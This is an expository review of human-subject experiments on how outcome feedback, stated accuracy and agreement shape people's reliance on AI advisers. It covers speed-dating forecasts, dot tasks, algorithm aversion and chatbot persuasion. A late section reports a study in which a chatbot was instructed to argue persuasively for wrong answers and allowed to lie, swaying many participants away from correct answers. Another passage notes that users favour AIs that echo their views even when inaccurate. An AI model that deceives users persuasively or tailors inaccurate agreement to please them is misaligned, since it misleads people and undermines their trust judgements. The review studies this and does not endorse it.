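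Those figures are weak evidence about learning from outcomes, because the researchers had also told the second group whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants could hardly have worked this out from ten trials with three errors, since distinguishing 70% accuracy from 80% takes about 80 observations by ordinary statistical standards. Perhaps more strikingly, about a quarter of these participants still answered incorrectly after reading the correct answer.

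Recognising the problem did not make the final decisions significantly more accurate. The table shows how many percentage points people gained between their first answer and their final one, over the 30 photographs without feedback:

| AI's confidence | No support in practice | Feedback and explanation in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Well calibrated | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Too high | 7.2 | 8.0 |

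With the overconfident AI, people who had the extra information followed wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often. They trusted both its confidence and its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. In the dot-task model, they lowered *b* without learning to use *c* better. Participants in the dot task avoided this, but they saw many more outcomes and had a much clearer signal. Li and colleagues changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much the feedback itself contributed. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that a short training session with feedback will improve later work without it.

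### When the AI is almost always right

An AI that people would want to use at work is usually right much more than half the time, which makes its errors slow to learn from. If each answer has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the figures are:

| AI's accuracy | Average errors in 50 trials | Users who see no errors in 50 trials | Trials needed for 25 errors, on average |
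|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | practically none | 50 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 250 |
| 96% | 2 | 13% | 625 |
| 98% | 1 | 36% | 1,250 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% | 2,500 |

If an AI is right 98% of the time, about 36% of users would see no errors in 50 trials, the length of the dot task (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). Even with perfect feedback, these users would have no direct evidence about when the AI errs. They also couldn't be sure of its overall accuracy, since 50 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%. Another 37% would see exactly one error and might generalize too much from it, like the assembly-line player who first blamed small red circles.

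Accuracy this high is no longer unusual on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people, and the best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, so someone who uses such a model to read photographs would see more errors than the overall rate suggests, and someone who uses it only for text would see fewer. The text user could become very confident in the model and then carry that confidence over to photographs.

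Users of a very accurate AI also have less to gain from learning when it errs. In the dot task, accepting every answer scored 50% and perfect use of the signal scored 97%. With the same clear signal but an AI that was right 98% of the time, accepting every answer would score 98% and perfect use about 99.6%. For many purposes the extra 1.6 points would not be worth the effort, but they matter when a mistake costs far more than a success earns, as in the assembly-line game.

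## Speed-dating forecasts with the true outcome shown

Every participant in the assembly-line game, the noisy-image task and the dot task saw the outcomes, so those experiments couldn't measure the effect of feedback. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* by randomly assigning which participants saw outcomes. The participants forecast whether two people who had met at a speed-dating event would go on a second date.

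The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 711 from Prolific. Participants read about 12 real couples, including how each person had rated the other on qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity, and estimated each couple's chance of a second date as a percentage. The first two couples were practice. After all 12, participants saw the same couples again with an AI's forecast beside each one and could revise their estimates. The AI was a statistical model that was about 79% accurate on couples it had not been trained on.

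Each participant was in one of six groups. The groups differed in whether participants received feedback and in which explanation they saw: none, a chart of what most influenced the model's predictions overall, or a chart of what influenced its prediction for the couple on the screen. People in the feedback groups learned after each revised forecast whether the couple had gone on a second date. Everyone completed their first forecasts before seeing any outcome, so feedback could affect only the revisions.

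### Reliance rose more than accuracy

Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first forecast − final forecast) / (first forecast − AI's forecast)

If a participant first forecasts 50% and the AI forecasts 70%, moving to 60% gives a weight of (50 − 60) / (50 − 70) = 0.5. The weight can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. Moving to 90% gives a weight of 2, which the researchers call overshooting, and retreating to 30% gives −1, which they call contradicting. They excluded cases where the participant's first forecast and the AI's were less than 15 points apart, because the slider moved in five-point steps, which made small revisions difficult.

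The table shows the effect of feedback in standard deviations, which makes the measures comparable. For the three kinds of error, a negative number means forecasts improved.

| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | +0.30 | +0.27 |
| Absolute error | −0.16 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Squared error | −0.07 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
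| Square root of error | −0.22 | −0.15 |

Feedback clearly made people rely more on the AI, but its effect on accuracy depended on the measure. With a 15-point cut-off, feedback significantly reduced absolute error, the researchers' main measure, only in the first experiment. With the 5-point cut-off they had originally planned, the reduction was significant in both. Feedback did not significantly reduce squared error, which determined participants' pay, in either experiment.

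Explanations had no robust effect on reliance and no significant effect on accuracy. They didn't work better when combined with feedback either, although *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), an earlier version of the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, links that combination to better results across many studies.

### Going further than the AI

To find out why accuracy had not risen as much as reliance, Ahn and colleagues looked at how people revised their forecasts. With feedback, people overshot, moving past the AI's forecast, in 21.34% of cases, up from 8.48% without it. They contradicted the AI, moving away from its forecast, in 6.57% of cases, up from 3.17%. Together, these revisions rose from about 12% of cases to 28%. Overshooting raises the average weight of advice, so part of the increase in "trust" came from people who went further than the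 AI recommended.

An example shows what this does to accuracy. Suppose the AI says 70% and is exactly right about the odds, so that seven in ten such couples go on a second date. The participant's first forecast was 50%. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pay is 50 cents times one minus the squared error, as in the experiment:

| Final forecast | Weight of advice | Average absolute error | Average squared error | Average pay |
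|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 31.5 cents |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 37.5 cents |
| 70% | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 39.5 cents |
| 90% | 2 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 37.5 cents |

The participant who overshoots to 90% earns no more on average than one who ignores the AI, but has the lowest absolute error in the table, and would have an even lower one at 100%. Exaggerating a forecast lowers the average absolute error whenever the outcome is more likely than not, while the average squared error is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability.

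This makes the gain in the first experiment hard to interpret. Feedback helped most when accuracy was measured by the square root of error, which gives occasional large misses the least weight. The gain was smaller on absolute error and not detectable on squared error. More extreme forecasts would produce that pattern even if people had learned nothing about which of the AI's forecasts to trust. Ahn and colleagues similarly explain the pattern by noting that the feedback groups had more very good forecasts but also more very bad ones, and that squaring magnifies the bad ones.

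The researchers had originally planned to measure how well a participant's forecasts ranked the couples who went on a second date above those who did not. Exaggeration alone would not improve this ranking. Feedback improved it significantly in the first experiment and worsened it, though not significantly, in the second. The researchers consider the measure too unstable with only ten couples per person.

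### Why one outcome says little

Ahn and colleagues also looked at cases where people had moved toward the AI's forecast but their own first forecast turned out to be closer to the true outcome. People who saw outcomes then relied on the AI less when forecasting for the next couple, and that forecast tended to be worse. People without feedback showed no significant drop in reliance, as one would expect, since they could not know that their first forecast had been closer. This analysis and the one on overshooting were exploratory, so they suggest an explanation but do not test it.

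A single backfire is very little evidence about the quality of a forecast of this kind, though reacting to one seems natural. If the AI forecasts a 70% chance of a second date and is right about the odds, three in ten such couples will still not go on one. In each of those cases, someone whose initial estimate was 50% would have done better to ignore the advice. The chance of this never happening across ten such couples is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so nearly everyone who gets ten such forecasts from a perfectly calibrated adviser will see at least one backfire.

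How much should one failure change a person's mind? Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that the AI's 70% forecasts are accurate and a 20% chance that they are worthless, with the couples really being coin tosses. A miss has a probability of 30% if the AI is good and 50% if it is worthless. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the AI is good falls to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.24 / 0.34 ≈ 71%.

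A hit would raise it to about 85%. Neither result justifies a large change in how the person uses the next forecast. Telling a 70% success rate from a coin toss takes about 47 outcomes (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level), almost five times the number of scored couples in the experiment. Learning which kinds of couple the AI misjudges would take far more.

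In the assembly-line game with a clean boundary, a wrong verdict on a small red circle was firm evidence that the AI would be wrong about other small red circles. In speed dating, feedback is just as immediate, but the outcome depends on luck as well as the adviser's quality. Kahneman and Klein would call this a low-validity environment, where people can form strong impressions from outcomes without gaining much skill.

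Ahn and colleagues compare their feedback to everyday use of a voice assistant, where people can often tell at once whether an answer was right. They also liken the task to loan approval, diagnosis and sentencing, which are just as uncertain but have outcomes that arrive much later, if at all. The experiment suggests that people may lose less by never seeing those outcomes than one would expect, at least over the first ten cases.

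### A run of confident errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants played a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. On each of 60 trials, they saw a question, the AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then found out whether they were correct. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not look up the answers.

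Normally the AI was right 70% of the time, with a confidence of 45–85% when right and 20–55% when wrong. One group had only these normal trials. A second group had 10 normal trials, then five in which the AI was wrong with a confidence of 70% or more, then 45 normal ones. The second group bet less, an average of 5 cents compared with 7, and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time compared with 89%. After the five confident errors, the second group's winnings grew by about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents for the first group.

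Five such errors in a row meant the AI had really changed, because it was never that confident in a wrong answer when it was behaving normally. Caution made sense at that point, but people remained cautious long after the AI had gone back to normal. In a further analysis covering different numbers of confident errors, those who had seen five were judging almost as well as the unaffected group by the last 20 questions (90% correct versus 92%), but they were still betting 5.3 cents instead of 6.8. Participants could bet on the AI being wrong as well as right, so the low bets indicate lasting doubt about their own ability to tell when it was right, rather than simply a belief that it was usually wrong.

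A single confident error had no significant effect on bets, so people do not always give up on an AI after one bad experience. But when the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, distrust spread to the other subject, where bets also fell, though by less. People who overgeneralise like this have learned from feedback that the AI makes errors but have misjudged which questions it is likely to get wrong.

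Everyone in the game saw the outcomes, and the researchers varied only the AI's errors. The results therefore show how errors affect people who learn of them, but not how people would have done without feedback. Without feedback, presumably the five errors would have harmed later bets less, but people would also have had no warning if the AI had kept making errors.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

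An older set of experiments found that feedback made people less willing to use a model. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast how well business students had performed relative to their classmates, using information from their applications. They randomly assigned participants to see 15 of a statistical model's forecasts with the true results, to make 15 forecasts of their own and see the results, to do both, or to skip this stage. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students. The choice applied to all ten, and participants got no feedback between forecasts.

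People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. They also had less confidence in it, about 2.5 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen nothing. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. Across all five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both the model's forecasts and their own saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

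In the student task, people could not easily see how much better the model was. Participants earned a $1 bonus for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Over ten students, the model would have earned an average of $1.78, against $1.38 for the participants. At those rates, someone watching 15 forecasts would see the model come that close fewer than three times and themselves about twice, so people often saw the model miss.

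But noise cannot be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the experiment but had people rank American states by number of airline passengers. The model was off by about 4 ranks on average and the participants by about 8. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it. In the larger of two such studies, with 1,036 people, this held even for those who had seen the model outperform them. In the smaller one, the difference for that subgroup was not statistically significant.

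Feedback increased reliance on the AI in Ahn's speed-dating experiment and reduced it in Dietvorst's. One reason may be that Ahn's participants could move as far toward each forecast as they liked, whereas Dietvorst's had to give up control completely or do without the model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

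Expectations probably matter as well. Before seeing any results, Dietvorst's participants had more confidence in the model than in themselves, and its errors may have disappointed them. In the dot-task model, feedback lowers trust when the AI does worse than a person expected and raises it when the AI does better. An experiment without feedback could therefore overstate or understate reliance, depending on what people expected at the start.

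People do not always start out distrusting algorithms. In a repeated investment game, *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) found that participants were about equally willing at the start to follow a human adviser (56%) and an unexplained algorithm (58%). By the seventh day, adoption was 16 percentage points higher for the algorithm. Adoption later dropped and then recovered for both, with no significant difference between them. The participants came from Mechanical Turk and may have been more comfortable with technology than most people.

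### Feedback that changed little

Feedback does not always change how much people rely on advice. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi asked laypeople to predict whether real defendants from Florida would reoffend within two years, with advice from a model that was right 68% of the time. Participants in one study got no feedback, while those in another learned after each of 50 trials whether the defendant had reoffended. Seeing the outcomes did not make participants more likely to follow the advice, even when it was mostly correct at the beginning.

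One possible reason is that participants in the study without outcomes already saw the model's overall accuracy, 68%, with every piece of advice. Feedback could therefore add little except information about which defendants the model misjudged, and that is hard to learn from 50 cases when the outcomes are so uncertain. The comparison is also between two studies, so it is weaker evidence than random assignment within one study would be.

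Two more recent experiments study learning over repeated decisions but do not isolate the effect of feedback. *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025) had 288 people predict house prices and varied how transparent and complex the AI's rules were. In the forecasting game of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants saw the outcome after every round in the first two blocks and after every four rounds in the third. They also had more practice by the third block, so simply comparing it with the earlier blocks could not separate the effect of less frequent feedback from that of experience.

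## Speed-dating forecasts with the true outcome withheld

Half of the groups in Ahn's speed-dating experiment never learned how the dates turned out, but still had to decide how far to trust the AI. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied how people make that decision without knowing the outcomes. They suspected that people assume their own confident answers are correct and judge the AI by whether it agrees with them.

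Their participants also read about speed dates, but answered a yes-or-no question: did this person want to see the other again? In a pilot study, 315 people answered such questions and rated their confidence. From the cases that people felt sure about, the researchers picked 20 on which at least 80% had given the same answer. This majority answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in 6. The researchers then wrote the predictions of three AIs, each right on exactly 14 of the 20 cases (70%), but not the same 14:

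| AI | Agrees with the majority | Right where the majority is right (14 cases) | Right where the majority is wrong (6 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 20 of 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Medium agreement | 14 of 20 | 11 | 3 |
| Low agreement | 8 of 20 | 8 | 6 |

In the main experiment, 301 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk each got one of these AIs. For each case, they gave an answer, saw the AI's, gave a final answer and moved on without learning who was right. After the 20 cases, they judged 10 more, chosen because people tend to be unsure about them. All three AIs gave identical answers to these 10, so any difference in reliance had to come from the first 20.

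People relied more on the AI that had agreed with them more. The switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which people adopted the AI's answer, was about half a standard deviation higher with the high-agreement AI than with the low-agreement one, and the fraction for the medium-agreement AI fell in between. Switching rose with agreement whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, so agreement made people follow the AI more without helping them tell good advice from bad. They also rated the high-agreement AI as more accurate, competent, reliable and understandable.

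Yet the high-agreement AI had the least potential to improve participants' scores. Someone who always answered with the majority would score 14 out of 20 with or without it. The low-agreement AI was right on all six cases where the majority was wrong, so a person who knew when to follow it could have scored 20, but participants had no way of knowing when. It was also wrong in 6 of its 12 disagreements with the majority, so following it every time would have been no better than always answering with the majority.

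### When agreement is a good guide

The agreement heuristic is not foolish. Suppose a person is right with probability *h* and an AI with probability *a*, on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, so that one being wrong makes the other no more or less likely to be wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

The table compares two AIs, one right 60% of the time and one right 80% of the time:

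| Person's accuracy | Agreement with the 60% AI | Agreement with the 80% AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 54% | 62% | 8 points |
| 90% | 58% | 74% | 16 points |
| 100% | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

Judging two AIs by how often they agree with you ranks them correctly as long as you do better than chance, because the more accurate AI agrees with you more often. But this heuristic makes both AIs look worse than they are, and it is slow. If one AI is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, a person who is right 70% of the time will agree with them in 62% and 54% of cases. Telling those rates apart takes about 300 cases by ordinary statistical standards. Someone who saw the outcomes could tell the AIs apart in about 42, so even under ideal conditions, people without outcomes need about seven times as much experience to learn how accurate an AI is.

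People who know their own accuracy can correct for the underestimate by solving the formula for *a*. With 62% agreement and *h* = 0.7, the AI's accuracy is (0.62 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 80%. Someone who wrongly believes they are right 90% of the time would estimate it at (0.62 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 65%. Overconfident people will therefore tend to underrate an AI, as Lu and Yin also warn.

Shared errors are a bigger problem because they can reverse the ranking. If a person and an AI are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of cases. But agreement can range from 40%, if they are never wrong on the same case, to 100%, if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. The three AIs in the experiment are equally accurate but span this whole range. Errors might coincide because, for example, the person and the AI both give too much weight to how attractive one dater found the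 other.

Other kinds of agreement can mislead people too. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 75% whether its photo-based and data-based verdicts agreed or conflicted, yet participants followed it more when the verdicts agreed. On matters of opinion, which may have no ground truth, *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that people rated AI models that shared their views as more competent and trustworthy. People using the agreement heuristic would therefore judge an assistant favorably if it adapted its answers to each user, even if those answers were inaccurate.

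### The same habit with human advisers

Psychologists had studied how people judge human advisers long before this. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, that they form a view of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. If people also count disagreements as errors, an adviser can lose a good reputation by correctly disagreeing with them.

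The psychologists Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung tested the agreement heuristic directly in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. Participants glimpsed two boxes of dots, said which held more, heard the recorded opinion of one of several advisers, and answered again. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each participant was right about 71% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and all of them saw their own overall accuracy after each block of trials.

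In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' errors. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time, so the formula predicts that they would agree with participants about 62% and 54% of the time. Even without feedback, the more accurate advisers had more influence on people's answers. The feedback and no-feedback groups did not differ significantly, but with 23 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

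The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. The table shows the two most revealing advisers, over ten trials in which the participant is right seven times:

| Adviser | Agrees when participant is right (7 trials) | Agrees when participant is wrong (3 trials) | Adviser's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but disagreeing | 5.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
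| Inaccurate but agreeing | 5.5 | 2.5 | 60% | 80% |

The two advisers behave identically when the participant is right. When the participant is wrong, the first usually corrects the mistake and the second usually repeats it. Across all four advisers in this experiment, people without feedback based their trust ratings on whether an adviser agreed with them, and accuracy had no detectable effect. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but agreement still had some effect.

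People judged the advisers slightly better in their answers than in their ratings. Even without feedback, accurate advisers moved people's answers a little more than inaccurate ones, though the result was only borderline statistically significant. Pescetelli and Yeung think that people give agreement more weight when they are confident in their own answer. This would help them judge advisers. For example, suppose someone is right on 90% of the cases they feel sure about and 50% of the others, with equal numbers of each. Agreement on the unsure cases is no evidence of an adviser's accuracy. On the confident cases, agreement rates for the 80% and 60% accurate advisers differ by 16 points, compared with 8 across all cases. By counting only the confident cases, the person could tell the two advisers apart after about 140 cases in total, instead of 300.

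This works only if confidence is a good sign of being right. In the speed-dating experiment, the majority was wrong on six of the 20 confident cases, and an AI that got those six right would have seemed to be making obvious mistakes.

People's own confidence can also lead them to trust the wrong adviser. In a third dot experiment, all the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with the participant equally often, but one tended to agree when the participant was already confident. People without feedback trusted that adviser most, while people with feedback trusted it least, although not every difference between advisers was significant. The preference of people with feedback was better because agreement is more useful when one is unsure.

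Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated networks of people who advise one another, some biased towards one answer and some towards the other. Without feedback, the simulated people came to trust those who shared their bias. This tendency weakened as more decisions were followed by feedback, which suggests that even occasional feedback may help.

### Confidence when people and the AI disagree

Lu and Yin's third experiment tested how people's confidence in their own judgments affected their reliance on an AI. The 402 participants received no feedback. The AI agreed with the majority on 8 of the first 12 cases and disagreed on 4. The researchers varied whether the disagreements, and most of the agreements, fell on cases that people felt sure about. They expected agreement on those cases to raise reliance and disagreement to lower it, but neither effect appeared in general. Disagreement on cases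 people felt sure about significantly lowered reliance only when most of the agreements had also fallen on such cases.

This could be a problem for people who feel they know little about a subject. If they mostly agree with an AI on questions where they are guessing, they may not be alarmed when it contradicts one of the few things they are sure of. But the evidence is weaker than in the first experiment. The groups turned out to differ in how often people agreed with the AI, so the researchers analysed only the 308 participants who had agreed with it on at most eight cases. Selecting people by what they did after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways.

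A later experiment varied both agreement with the AI and outcome feedback. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022), Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested within three years. On the 10 hard cases among the first 15, the researchers switched between two equally accurate algorithms so that the AI matched the participant's own answer one, five or nine times. Some participants, chosen at random, learned the outcome after each case. Everyone then judged 15 more cases without feedback.

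Among people who received no feedback, those whose AI had agreed with them on five hard cases rated their confidence in their own predictive ability 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those whose AI had agreed with them on one. A further rise at nine agreements was smaller and less certain. Among people who had seen outcomes, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence. The extra confidence had little basis, because participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases. When people do no better than chance, they can learn almost nothing about their own accuracy or the AI's from how often they agree.

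Agreement with the AI had little effect on how much people relied on it. In an additional analysis of difficult cases, people relied on the AI more when its predictions had matched theirs five times rather than once, but only if they received no feedback. The result may differ from that of the first speed-dating experiment partly because the researchers varied agreement on hard cases rather than on ones where people felt sure. They also told everyone that the AI's stated probabilities were well calibrated, so participants could learn less about the AI from agreement. The test was not very sensitive, because 369 of the 862 recruits failed attention checks and the remaining 493 were spread over 18 conditions.

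Feedback lowered reliance in this experiment, as it did in Dietvorst's but not in Ahn's. Among people whose AI had rarely matched them, final answers in the second part agreed with the AI's 66% of the time after feedback and 76% without it.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

An organisation that cannot show staff the outcome of every decision may still be able to tell them how accurate the AI has been overall. Lu and Yin tested such aggregate feedback in their second experiment, with 466 people. Over the first 20 cases, the AI agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% and was right on either 50% or 80%. Participants then learned its accuracy on those cases.

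This time people relied more on the AI with the higher accuracy, by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and the level of agreement had no significant overall effect. People seem to have judged the AI by its announced accuracy instead of by agreement. Part of the change may come from the design, because the two levels of agreement were only 30 points apart. In the first experiment, only the 60-point gap between the lowest and highest levels had produced a significant difference.

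When the announced accuracy was 80%, people relied slightly less on the AI that had agreed with them more, though this difference could be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate AI began to doubt themselves. The agreement formula shows why they might. If an AI is right 80% of the time, agrees with someone on half the cases, and makes errors independently of theirs, that person would seem to be right only 50% of the time. With 80% agreement, they would seem to be right every time. The majority's real accuracy was 70% in both groups. Even when people know the AI's accuracy, then, its agreement with them can mislead them about their own.

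In the first experiment in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 people judged 40 speed dates with help from an AI. Some read at the start that the AI was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large data set, and others read nothing about its accuracy. The AI made the same predictions for everyone. Halfway through, a screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the AI's, which was always 80%.

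Before that screen, people who had read a figure of 90% or 95% followed the AI more than the others. Afterwards the stated figure still had an effect, but it accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in switch fractions, down from about 6%. A bonus of 10 cents per correct prediction made no detectable difference.

Reliance rose after the screen in every group, even among people who had been told the AI was 95% accurate and then saw a figure of 80%. They were probably comparing the AI's accuracy with their own rather than with the earlier claim, since only 68 of the 1,994 participants had been at least as accurate as the AI. Because everyone saw the screen, some of the rise could have come from people getting used to the task. If reliance does depend on comparing the two accuracies, people who never learn their own lack one of the two figures they need.

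In two further experiments, the AI's claimed accuracy sometimes still affected reliance after people had seen contrary results. Once people saw that the AI had been right only 55% of the time, claims of 60% and 90% no longer led to significantly different reliance. But claims of 50% and 90% still did. In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, observed accuracy affected reliance whichever claim participants had read. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that both stated and observed accuracy generally influenced reliance more than the AI's confidence in its predictions did.

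People may put too much faith in an accuracy figure based on a short trial. An AI that gets 16 of 20 cases right has an observed accuracy of 80%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. Yin and colleagues warn that a few early errors could turn people against an accurate AI.

People may not defer to an AI even when they have a correct and reliable figure for its accuracy. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people who had learned that an AI was right 90% of the time were only 65% accurate with its help, though they would have scored far higher by accepting all its answers.

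## Chatbot advisers with and without the correct answer revealed

Most of the advisers described so far gave a verdict and, at most, a short explanation. A chatbot can also argue for its answer and respond to a user's doubts. Weak arguments might expose a bad adviser even when nobody reveals the correct answer, or fluent ones might distract people from its bad record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on how people's trust in a chatbot adviser changes over several conversations.

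### Thirty questions and five conversations

The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at an American university. They began by answering 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The researchers wrote questions that people find hard. For example, if someone in a canoe on a swimming pool drops a rock overboard, does the water level rise or fall? (It falls.) In the first two experiments, participants got 49% right, about what they would have scored by guessing at random.

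Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" and answered them again. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to defend for each question, asked it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. In the instructions, they warned participants only that the adviser might not always be correct.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. The researchers picked these questions from the ones the participant had answered most confidently, two of them rightly and two wrongly, and arranged the adviser's positions like this:

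| Adviser | Where the participant was right (2 questions) | Where the participant was wrong (2 questions) | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Agrees on both | Disagrees on both | 2 of 4 |
| Mixed | Agrees on one | Agrees on one | 2 of 4 |
| Unhelpful | Disagrees on both | Agrees on both | 2 of 4 |

All three advisers agreed with the participant equally often, so participants could not use the agreement heuristic to distinguish them. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's first answer. The main outcome measure was how often the adviser persuaded participants to switch.

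### When participants felt unsure

In Experiment 1, 123 participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. In Experiment 2, another 128 followed the same procedure without this feedback. The fifth question was one that the participant had felt very unsure about, and the adviser was right about it half of the time, whatever its record. It persuaded the following shares of participants:

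| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback (Experiment 1) | Without feedback (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, the adviser was less persuasive when it had a worse record. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right every time.

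Even with feedback, the unhelpful adviser persuaded 61% of participants. Some of them might have switched anyway, since they had little confidence in their first answers. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of all participants would have switched by chance. But participants had rated this adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, and an adviser that is always wrong about two-option questions is easy to use, because the other option is always right. In the dot task, too, many people failed to learn a reversed signal, even after 50 trials.

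Feedback revealed that the adviser was wrong but not why. Participants thought it about as likely that the unhelpful adviser had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). People should ignore an adviser that is guessing, since it will be right about half the time on such questions, but if it always argues for the wrong answer, they should choose the opposite.

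The conversations also made people much more confident without making them more accurate. In Experiment 1, average confidence in the fifth answer rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

### Random assignment to feedback

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants may have differed in more than the feedback they received. To rule this out, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned the 420 students in Experiment 3 to get feedback or not. They also randomly assigned the adviser's record, which was now either all right or all wrong. Some participants had conversations, while others saw only a one-line hint that called an answer correct without giving an argument. This produced eight groups of 39 to 61 people.

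The researchers also made people harder to persuade. The fifth question was now the one that the participant had been most confident about among those they got right, with an average confidence of 95%. The adviser still disagreed, so its final advice was always false, and everyone it persuaded gave up a right answer for a wrong one. By chance alone, only about 3% would have switched. In this table, lower figures are better:

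| Format | All right, with feedback | All right, without feedback | All wrong, with feedback | All wrong, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 67% | 38% | 21% | 48% |
| Hint | 25% | 19% | 6% | 16% |

In conversations, feedback reduced persuasion from 48% to 21% when the adviser had a bad record but raised it from 38% to 67% when it had a good one. With about 50 people in each group, both differences are about three times their standard error, so neither is likely to be due to chance. Without feedback, the ten-point difference between the two records could easily be due to chance.

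Here feedback made people trust a good adviser more and a bad one less, whereas it had raised reliance in Ahn's speed-dating experiment and lowered it in Dietvorst's. It did not make people more or less gullible overall, since the simple average of reliance over both records was 44% with feedback and 43% without.

Conversations persuaded many more people than hints did (42% versus 17% overall), but with feedback the adviser's record mattered for hints as well. On the main measure, the effect of the record did not differ significantly between the two. People may therefore have simply learned that the source is usually right or usually wrong, rather than developing personal trust through talking. The evidence for this is not very strong, because the record mattered somewhat more in conversations on a secondary measure, the change in people's confidence.

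### The first error of a good adviser

The feedback in Experiment 3 was immediate, accurate and complete, yet two-thirds of the people who got it after conversations with a helpful adviser ended up with a wrong answer to the fifth question, which they had originally got right. They had seen that the adviser was right on all four earlier questions, including two where it corrected an answer they felt sure about. They had learned how often it was right, but they could not have learned when it would be wrong, because it had made no errors until then and nothing marked the fifth question as different.

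Following the adviser was a reasonable bet. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so their confidence was a poor guide. Suppose that, after seeing four right answers, a participant puts the chance that the adviser will be right again at 5 in 6, or 83%. (This is what a standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives for four successes in four attempts.) With two options, exactly one side of a disagreement is right. If their errors are independent, the chance that it is the adviser is

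(0.83 × 0.45) / (0.83 × 0.45 + 0.17 × 0.55) ≈ 80%.

Trusting the adviser led to a wrong answer every time because the researchers had picked a question that the participant had answered correctly. The 67% therefore measures the harm of trusting a good adviser when it is wrong, but not the benefit when it is right.

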